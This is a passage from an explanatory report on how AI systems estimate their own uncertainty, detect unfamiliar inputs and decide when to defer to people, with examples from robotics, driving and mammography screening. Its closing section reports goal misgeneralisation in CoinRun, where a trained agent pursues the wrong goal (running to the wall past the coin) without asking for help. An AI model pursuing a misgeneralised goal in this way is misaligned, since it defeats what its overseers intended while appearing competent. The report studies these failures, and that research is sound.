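Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate, but *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports that these estimates stayed almost constant at every sample size. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues conclude that the estimates are relative, not absolute. They may still rank inputs usefully. Shithil and Liu saw uncertainty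 fall when they increased the training data from 20 to 200 recorded attempts, though only for one type of failure in one task.

To avoid these problems, a system can model the training data directly and flag inputs with low probability, but Li and colleagues show why this can mislead. Suppose familiar and new readings are equally common and follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 for familiar readings and 2 for new ones. A reading of −2 is rare among familiar readings, so the model flags it, yet it is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as new. The model does not flag a reading of 1, though it is equally likely to be either. The right decision depends on what new inputs are like, and the training data do not contain any.

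Developers can supply examples of unfamiliar things during training, but these have to resemble what the system will later encounter. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then classified bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice.

### Setting the threshold

A common method is to score a set of familiar inputs that the system did not train on and set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of them as new. This fixes the false alarm rate as long as ordinary conditions stay the same, but not how many new inputs the detector will catch, which depends on inputs nobody has collected yet. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Some digits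 had high uncertainty and some clothes had very low uncertainty, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

Even a detector that sounds good can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one moment in 1,000 is new to the system, and that the detector catches 95% of these moments and also goes off in 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 moments there are 100 new ones, of which it catches 95. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

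$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

This would be unworkable for an operator. If the system checks its situation once a second, it raises about 183 alarms an hour, of which three or four are real. At 20 seconds each, an operator would need slightly more than an hour to deal with them, so one machine would take up a person's whole working day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1% while the system still detected as many new situations.

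In practice the moments are not independent. A strange object stays in view for several seconds, so the system can merge the resulting alarms into one and ignore alarms that last only an instant. This reduces interruptions, but rare events remain hard to detect without many false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare new inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, is more informative when new inputs are rare.

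### Blind spots

All of these scores depend on what the system can perceive. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its features do not distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. The same feature values appeared many times in training, so the input's distance from the training data is zero, and it contains nothing unfamiliar that would make an ensemble's predictions differ.

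Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an observation $o$ a blind spot if the action the agent has learned for it is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces $o$. The agent cannot find blind spots by examining its own inputs. If it cannot tell an ambulance from a car, for example, someone who can has to point out the blind spot.

MIT News' *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* describes a method in which a supervisor watches the agent and corrects it when its action is unacceptable. Each time the agent acts, its observation gets a label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The labels conflict because white cars and ambulances produce the same observation. In one example, the system acts correctly nine times out of ten, so a majority vote would label the situation safe.

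A single "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but "acceptable" labels cannot completely rule one out. If one white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, there is still a 35% chance that the first ten are all cars. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels. It alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how often a blind spot produces each label, until the estimates settle. A classifier then extends the results to observations the agent has not yet encountered. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. In use, the agent asks for help whenever the predicted chance of a blind spot is high enough.

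The tests used two video games, with a program acting as the supervisor. In a version of Flappy Bird, the bird had to fly low near copper pipes, but the agent could not tell copper from steel. An agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, more than half of the way from −316 to 13. An agent that learned from expert demonstrations scored −373, worse than never asking. An expert follows a different path from the agent's, so demonstrations can miss the situations where the agent makes mistakes.

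Corrections leave a similar gap, because a good supervisor steers the agent away from danger early and the agent gets no labels for the most dangerous situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues improved the results by predicting where the agent would have gone next and labelling those situations too. The method also uses a lot of supervision, up to 50,000 labels in some runs, and a human supervisor would react more slowly than a program. Most importantly, somebody has to be watching the first time the agent meets something new, such as an ambulance.

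### When detection is possible at all

A better algorithm might avoid these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what any algorithm can achieve if it trains only on familiar examples and must then detect new ones of unknown kind and frequency. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, an algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its type of classifier can reach in every situation the assumptions allow.

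They proved that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and new inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain blurred shape appears in 1% of familiar images and 10% of new ones. Flagging it reduces errors only if new images make up more than about 9% of the total. That share can't be determined from the training data, so no algorithm can make the right choice in every case. The ambulance is an extreme example of overlap, because the same observation comes from both familiar and new situations.

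Even without overlap, detection can fail because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where new inputs may lie. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that meeting this condition offers little reassurance. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reports similar results for AUROC. In both papers, Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

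In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make detection possible. They allowed any kind of classifier and, in some cases, let the number of examples needed depend on the unknown data.

| Assumption about familiar and new inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general |
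| At least a known distance separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a region without holes or dents | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it takes |

In the two middle rows, a fixed number of examples is enough if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

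If new inputs are known to lie more than a certain distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. This probably explains some of the success of detectors in practice, since photographs of very different subjects and styles may well have such a gap between them. But the gap must exist in the features that the detector uses. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not preserve that difference.

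### Detection on robots

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for humanoid robots that measures how unusual the robot's own sensor readings are. It learned from simulated recordings of normal movement and runs beside the robot's controller 50 times a second. From the recent readings, it computes an expected value $\mu_i$ and a normal spread $\sigma_i$ for each sensor channel $i$. The score for an actual reading $o_i$, leaving out a constant, is

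$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(o_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2\right]$$

so a small deviation in a normally steady joint can count for more than a large one in a joint that always shakes.

The team set the thresholds from three one-minute runs of normal operation on the real robot. The alarm goes off if any score exceeds its highest value in those runs by five standard deviations, or if the average score exceeds its highest value by three standard deviations. Checking each channel separately matters because a fault often shows up in only a few channels. An optional range check also flags readings outside their normal limits.

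In simulation, RAPT caught an average of 72% of abnormal episodes across four tasks, compared with 38% for the best older method, when thresholds allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes. Munn and colleagues also ran 15 normal trials on a real Unitree G1 robot and 63 with faults or disturbances, such as pushes, extra loads and motor failures.

| Monitor | Abnormal trials caught (of 63) | False alarms (of 15 normal trials) |
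|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

The monitor did much better than older methods, but 15 normal trials are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 20%. Most of the trials were also deliberately abnormal. If the observed rates held and one run in 100 went wrong in ordinary use, only about one alarm in eight would be real. The tests covered a single type of robot over short periods. The monitor will also treat any fault present in the calibration runs as normal.

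Besides raising an alarm, RAPT shows the operator which sensors deviated and when. After the event, a language model uses this information and a camera image to suggest possible causes. Its first suggestion was right in 12 of 16 cases, and the right cause was among its top three in all 16. But RAPT does not estimate how dangerous a deviation is, so a harmless one can stop the robot just as a serious fault can.

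SEVI, the system by Shithil and Liu, estimates danger directly. It protects a robot arm that is still learning a task by trial and error. Before each movement, a network predicts the risk $Q$ of a later safety violation, such as pressing too hard, along with the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. SEVI blocks the movement if

$$Q \geq \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} \geq \tau_{\text{epi}}$$

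and a separate recovery controller then moves the arm to a safer position. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds beforehand, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

In three three-hour sessions on a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 32 when it used predicted risk alone and 35 for an earlier method that also lacked an uncertainty estimate. Its final success rate was also higher, at 83% compared with 66% and 68%. Across all three tasks in the study, checking both risk and uncertainty led to fewer unsafe events than checking either alone. This is good evidence that danger and unfamiliarity are separate signals and that a robot benefits from having both.

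SEVI is weakest under distribution shift. When the team added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI flagged 57% of unsafe USB attempts, down from 82%, and raised false alarms on 9% of safe ones. In a simulated task of moving a nut onto a peg, it caught only 48% of unsafe attempts under shift, and it reduced unsafe events during training by only 13% compared with the earlier method. Shithil and Liu say that SEVI can't guarantee zero violations.

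The recovery controller learned from 200 human demonstrations on the USB task, all starting near failures that the team had anticipated. SEVI switches to it whenever uncertainty is high, but a truly new situation may be just as far from the recovery controller's own training data.

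## When should it decide for itself and when should it ask a person?

To decide whether to ask a person, a system needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty, but it also needs to consider how harmful a mistake would be, how disruptive a question would be, and how often the person would be wrong. The right choice can change from case to case and from hour to hour.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of asking

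Let $p$ be the probability that the system's own decision is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of asking, and $h$ the probability that the person gets the case wrong. If the system acts by itself, its expected cost is $pL$. If it asks, it pays $c$ for certain, and the person's mistakes add $hL$ on average. Asking is cheaper when

$$pL > c + hL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{L} + h$$

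Suppose that an error counts as a loss of 1,000, a question counts as a loss of 5, and the person errs in 1% of cases. The system should then ask when its chance of being wrong is above 5/1,000 + 0.01 = 1.5%. If that chance is 0.2%, the average loss is 2 from acting and 15 from asking, so the system should act. If it is 20%, the average loss is 200 from acting and still 15 from asking, so the system should ask.

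Distribution shift can make the system mistake the second case for the first. It then reports an error probability of 0.2% when the true figure is 20%, so it acts, at an expected cost of 200 instead of 15. If it reports 20% when the true figure is 0.2%, it asks a needless question, at a cost of 15 instead of 2. Overconfidence therefore adds 185 to the expected cost of a case, while underconfidence adds only 13. Where conditions may have changed, it makes sense to ask more often than the reported probabilities suggest, as long as at least about one in 15 of the extra questions catches an overconfident decision.

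As errors become more serious, $c/L$ shrinks and the threshold approaches $h$. When a mistake could kill someone, $c$ hardly matters, and the system only has to compare its own error rate with the person's. Both $c$ and $h$ depend on circumstances. For instance, a driver with a few seconds to take over will probably make more mistakes than one with time to look around.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the classic version of this rule, which leaves out the person. In the model, as described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a classifier incurs one loss for an error and another for declining to answer, and it should decline whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. In the example above, the loss from declining is $c + hL = 15$, and Chow's rule gives the same threshold of 1.5%.

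Chow also showed that developers can work out the error rate from the number of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% makes the system reject another 1,000 cases. Each of those had between a 1% and a 2% chance of being wrong, so the change prevents between 10 and 20 errors. Developers can calculate this without knowing the right answers, but the result is accurate only if the estimated probabilities are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct for errors that show up in past data, but not for the new errors that a later shift introduces.

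### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every rejected case as equally expensive, but people handle some cases better than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the model errs on 30% of them and the doctor on 40%, this makes matters worse. For another disease, the model might err on 4% of cases and the doctor on 1%, so deferring could pay although the model is fairly confident. The threshold has to vary with the input $x$:

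$$p(x) > \frac{c}{L} + h(x)$$

Madras and colleagues called their solution learning to defer. During training, the system makes a prediction for each case $i$ and also chooses whether to keep the case ($s_i = 0$) or pass it on ($s_i = 1$). The training minimises the loss of whoever decides:

$$\sum_i \left[(1 - s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\,\ell_i^{\text{person}}\right]$$

The system can reduce this sum by handing the person the cases where the person's loss is lower than its own. If the person's loss is the same in every case, the method becomes ordinary learning with a reject option.

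Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built both choices into one network by adding an output for "defer" next to the usual labels. The training data contain the right answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$ for each input. If $q$ stands for the network's output probabilities, the loss for one example is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

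The first term pushes up the probability of the right answer. The second pushes up the probability of deferring, but only on examples that the person got right. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the person is right about $x$. The loss is lowest when

$$q_y = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + a(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a(x)}{1 + a(x)}$$

If the most likely label has a probability of 70% and the person is right 90% of the time, these outputs are 0.37 and 0.47, and the network defers to the person. It defers whenever the person is more likely to be right than its own best guess, which is the cost rule with $c = 0$. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also accounts for the cost of asking. It sets the cost of deferral to a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount, which has the same form as $hL + c$.

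Training the classifier and the deferral decision together lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe data from two groups and an expert who is always right about one of them. Their classifier can only draw a straight boundary, which is too simple to handle both groups. It does badly on both when trained alone, but joint training can fit it to the other group and leave the first to the expert. In 200 simulated versions of a similar problem, the whole system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate with joint training than with a classifier that was trained separately and deferred whenever the expert seemed more likely to be right.

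The gain was smaller on photographs, where Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator from real people's answers. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time and the joint system 96.3%. The network classified 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. Separate training gave 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

Specialisation also makes the classifier dependent on the person. In the two-group simulations, the best results came when the classifier ignored every training example that the expert had got right. If that expert is unavailable, the classifier has to handle cases it never learned to handle.

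A system that combines a classifier with a person can also be less fair than either alone. In a test of abusive-tweet detection, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly.

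### When the person's reliability changes

These methods treat a person's skill as fixed, but it can fall as they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the earlier cost example, a rise in the person's error rate from 1% to 5% would raise the threshold for asking from 1.5% to 5.5%, so the system should keep more cases for itself as the person tires.

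Mou and colleagues added a memory to the part of the network that decides when to defer to a person. At each step, this part receives the new input and whether the person's last known answer was right. That feedback is available only for cases the network has handed over. They tested this on sequences of 50 photographs, first with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real crowd workers, then by replaying the workers' actual answers.

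| Worker's accuracy over the session | Simulated: no memory | Simulated: memory | Real answers: no memory | Real answers: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Slower decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The last gain on real answers is too small to distinguish from chance. The three workers were also unusual, because the team picked them from the only 18 of 2,571 workers in the dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session.

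For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist over a working week, with ups and downs based on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The memory raised the system's average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. But the team had exaggerated the ups and downs, because at their original, more realistic size they were too small to change the deferral decisions. Ordinary tiredness may therefore matter less than this result suggests.

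Most of the benefit came from learning when in the session the person usually becomes less accurate. Feedback on recent answers helped little, and withholding all of it on the photographs reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Relying on a learned pattern makes the system vulnerable when the person departs from it. When the team lowered the second worker's accuracy by a further 15 points for five images, the system's advantage during the dip shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7. When they extended the sequences beyond 50 images and made the third worker 10 points less accurate on the added images, the system did 1.6 points worse there than one without memory.

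The experiments also assume that only the person changes, not the task. A system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired person has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. They warn that employers could misuse the resulting records to monitor individual workers.

### A helper with blind spots

A rested person can still be consistently wrong about one kind of situation. The blind-spot method in the previous section relied on a supervisor who recognised every unacceptable action. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied the case where both the system and its human helper have blind spots.

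In one of two tests, an agent learned to drive on a simulated three-lane highway without ambulances. The helper, a program standing in for a person, drove well except near trucks. The final evaluation included both ambulances and trucks. To decide who should drive, the agent first looked for features that predicted the helper's actions but that the agent had learned to ignore, such as the position of an ambulance. When the two disagreed, the agent marked the situation as its own blind spot if such a feature was present, and otherwise attributed the disagreement to the helper's error. In situations from its own simulator, the agent treated its own choices as correct, so it marked a situation as the helper's blind spot if the helper's choice was much worse.

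Two classifiers then estimated the probability of a blind spot for the agent, $p_a$, and for the helper, $p_h$. The agent drove if $p_a \leq p_h$, and otherwise the helper did. The pair did much better than either alone, both in driving and in a fruit-catching game. They did almost as well as a hand-off policy trained in the test world itself, with access to its scores.

The team also checked whether harmless novelty would confuse the system. They added 20 features describing trees, which were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. A version that used every feature treated the red trees as a warning, so it always gave the helper control and did no better than the helper alone. The full method discarded the tree features because they did not help predict the helper's actions. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor substitute for estimating whether the system or the helper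 will do better.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left out situations that both the agent and the helper misjudge. Suppose an ambulance appears between two trucks, and the probability of a blind spot is 80% for the agent and 70% for the helper. The rule gives control to the helper, who will probably make a mistake. Slowing down might be better than letting either of them drive on, but the rule doesn't include that option.

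### Deferral in medical screening

Medical screening is a useful test of these ideas because hospitals eventually learn which patients had the disease. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) introduces CoDoC, a deferral system that works with a finished diagnostic model that hospitals may not be allowed to modify. CoDoC uses only the model's score, not the scan, to decide whether to accept the model's answer or send the scan to clinicians.

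CoDoC learns from past cases that include the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the model or the clinicians did better, and it defers to the clinicians where they did better. Cancers are rare, so few cases may fall in any one range, and CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. This smoothing helped most when there were few past cases.

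The team tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer in England, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC deferred some cases to this process and matched the cancer detection rate of using the process for every case. It would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and radiologists would have done an average of 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1.

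Deferral does not always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial products. For the two best products, Dvijotham and colleagues found that almost no gain was possible, even when they fitted the deferral rule to the test answers. The scores did not distinguish the cases in which radiologists did better than the product.

They also tested the model from the English test at a community screening centre in the United States, where it was less accurate. Using 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers, they retuned CoDoC without changing the diagnostic model. On other cases from the same centre, CoDoC found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than a single radiologist did, without a meaningful loss of specificity, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.4 to 13.2 points. It also needed only about half as many human readings. This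 is encouraging evidence that a deferral rule can compensate for a weakened model when it is retuned on local cases with known diagnoses, but it does not show that a rule learned in one hospital works unchanged in another.

All of these results come from old records. CoDoC's developers assume that radiologists would read a deferred scan exactly as they had read it among ordinary cases, though radiologists might work differently if they saw only difficult scans. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical.

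Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial in live screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,915 women in Sweden received either standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas, but it did not clear any scans by itself.

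| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% fewer readings.

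The trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation on old records, but it can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of helping them read the scans. It also did not test a shift between hospitals. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of women, and the trial used one version of one program, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The design limits the harm from a misleading score. If a scan that shows cancer gets a low score, one person still reads it instead of two, whereas CoDoC can clear a scan that no person has seen.

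### Why the deferral rule can fail along with the model

A deferral rule usually learns from the same kind of past cases as its model, so a change that causes the model to make more errors can also keep the rule from catching them. Suppose the model was wrong about only 0.2% of the low-scoring scans in the old data, so the rule lets the model clear such scans. The hospital then buys a new scanner that makes tumours look fainter. Scans with tumours now get low scores too, and the model is wrong about far more of the scans it clears. The rule still receives an ordinary low score for each one, so it does not call a radiologist.

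A network with a "defer" output has the same weakness. That output depends on the features the classifier uses, and training never determined how it should respond to inputs unlike the training data. A separate blind-spot detector may help only in part. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that if a noisy feature picks out 30% of ambulances, their system can hand over control for those. It would still miss the other 70%. Conformal prediction also depends on past cases that resemble the new ones.

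The estimate of the person's skill can become outdated at the same time. If radiologists have never worked with images from the new scanner, their error rate might rise from 1% to 10%. In the cost example, asking would still be better than acting with a 20% chance of error, which costs 200, but it would cost 105 instead of the 15 that the old data suggested.

Retuning on local cases can repair the rule, but the right answers may take a long time to arrive. In the English data for CoDoC, researchers followed the women for 39 months to establish who had cancer. A faster check is to hand a few random cases to the operator, whatever their scores. If the system reports an error probability of 0.2% and the true probability is 20%, a reliable operator would overrule it in about four of 20 such cases, rather than almost none. If the reported probability turns out to be right, those 20 questions have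 wasted 260, which is less than the system would lose by wrongly acting on two shifted cases.

Random checks work when a shift affects many cases, as a new scanner does, but they are little use for rare surprises such as the vase on the worktop. If one case in 1,000 is new to the system, a random sample of 20 cases has a 98% chance of including none of them.

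## What have experiments with machines that ask for help found?

A self-driving car or a robot acts several times a second, and each action affects the situation it faces next, whereas a program that misreads one mammogram does not change the next one. A car that asks for help too late may therefore already have left the road. Researchers have tested several ways of choosing when to ask, mostly in simulators and video games, and in most of the tests another program stood in for the human operator.

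### A driving system that asks and learns

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) combined adaptation and yielding in one system. Its planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses an ensemble of networks trained on recordings of an expert driver. For a scene $x$, network $k$ gives each possible path $y$ a score, $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if the expert would probably have taken that path.

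In a familiar scene the networks mostly agree. In a new one, each extrapolates differently, and one of them may strongly favour a dangerous path. Suppose that a car trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout, and three networks score three paths:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −7 | −9 |
| Sharp turn against the traffic | −8 | −1 | −7 | −8 |
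| Slowly around the curve | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

A planner with only the first network would drive across the island. RIP judges each path by its lowest score and picks the path for which that score is best:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

so it drives around the curve. (The full formula also rewards paths that end near the destination.) A milder version uses the average score instead of the lowest, and here it makes the same choice. The system's uncertainty is the variance of the scores for the path it has chosen:

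$$u(y^*) = \text{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

This is about 0.2 for the curve. It would have been 11.6 for the path across the island.

Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a set of test scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. Every system learned from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town. The tests included hills, roundabouts and turns at odd angles, none of which appeared in the training data. A trial counts as a success if the car reaches its destination without breaking a traffic rule or hitting anything.

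| Test scenes | One network | RIP, average score | RIP, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-angled turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Pessimism clearly helps, though judging by the lowest score is not reliably better than averaging. Both versions failed at more than half of the roundabouts. Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's variance, which measures disagreement between its networks, was a useful predictor of these crashes, but the single network's score was not.

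For scenes that pessimism cannot handle, they added requests for help and called the result AdaRIP. The preparation has two steps:

1. Draw several random samples, with repeats, from the recordings. Train one network on each, starting from different random parameters.
2. Set a threshold $\tau$ for the variance on separate validation data, so that the share of dangerous scenes without an alarm matches a level chosen beforehand.

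The car then repeats these steps as it drives:

1. Observe the scene $x$ and find the best path $y^*$ with RIP.
2. Compute the variance $u(y^*)$.
3. If $u(y^*) > \tau$, ask the expert for a path and use it in place of $y^*$. Store the scene and the expert's path, and update the networks on everything stored so far.
4. Convert the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and carry out the next one.

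Each answer from the expert gets the car through the current scene and reduces the system's uncertainty in similar scenes later. On the scenes where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations.

Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting. Their expert was the same autopilot that had produced the training data, so it responded immediately and drove in the same style as that data. They also chose the threshold using RIP's record of predicting crashes in the new test scenes, which a real car would not have before it first encountered a new kind of scene, such as a roundabout.

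### Asking when more than one option remains

Unlike AdaRIP's threshold, the one Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) chose in *Robots That Ask For Help* comes with a guarantee about how often the system will succeed. Their system, KnowNo (short for "Know When You Don't Know"), is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes several possible next steps and gives a confidence for each, and KnowNo decides which are plausible.

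It does this with conformal prediction, which gave the vehicle planner described earlier its safety margins and here produces a short list of options. Suppose that the robot's owner will accept a failure rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%. With a small set of practice scenarios, the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect 19 scenarios from the conditions in which the robot will work, and have a person mark the right option in each.
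2. Give each scenario the score $s_i = 1 - f_i$, where $f_i$ is the language model's confidence in the right option. A right option with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and one that the model nearly overlooked, at 0.05, gives 0.95.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(19 + 1)(1 - \varepsilon) = 18$. Say that it is 0.7.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.
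5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

If the robot is told to put "the cup" in the dishwasher, it might assign a confidence of 0.48 to a mug, 0.41 to a glass, 0.08 to a bowl and 0.03 to a jug. The mug and the glass remain plausible, so it asks which one the person means. If its confidence in the mug were 0.9, it would pick up the mug without asking.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scenario comes from the same conditions as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest old score is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. When that happens, the right option is on the list. The robot then succeeds, because it either acts on the only option listed or asks a person, who picks the right one. In experiments on several kinds of robots and tasks, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo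 reached the promised success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

Stricter guarantees need more data. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 practice scenarios, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list. For a task with several steps, the guarantee has to cover the whole task, because ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, would all succeed only about 35% of the time. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could succeed in 98% of kitchen tasks and 60% of garden tasks and still meet a 90% target if garden tasks were rare.

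Distribution shift weakens the guarantee because the new scenario is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Suppose the robot moves to a workshop full of unfamiliar tools, where the right option falls below 0.3, and is therefore missing from the list, in 40% of scenarios instead of 10%. If the only option on the list is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. New practice scenarios from the workshop would restore the guarantee, but somebody first has to notice that the old ones no longer apply.

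The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, and it limits the failure rate but not the number of questions. A user generally can't fix both in advance. They can set the failure rate and accept however many questions result, or choose how heavily each question counts in the previous section's cost rule and accept the resulting failure rate.

### The agent that ran past the coin

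KnowNo's robot asks for help choosing between two cups because the instruction is visibly ambiguous. But an agent can learn the wrong goal and pursue it without asking for help. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards, and it keeps the skills to pursue that goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past gaps and monsters to reach a coin. It learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) and receives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still jumped and dodged well, but it often ran past the coin to the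 wall. "Get the coin" and "get to the wall" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training data gave no basis for telling them apart, just as the coffee robot's data could not establish the value of a vase.

More varied training works surprisingly well here. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent seek it wherever it was. But a developer would vary the coin's position only after realising that it mattered.

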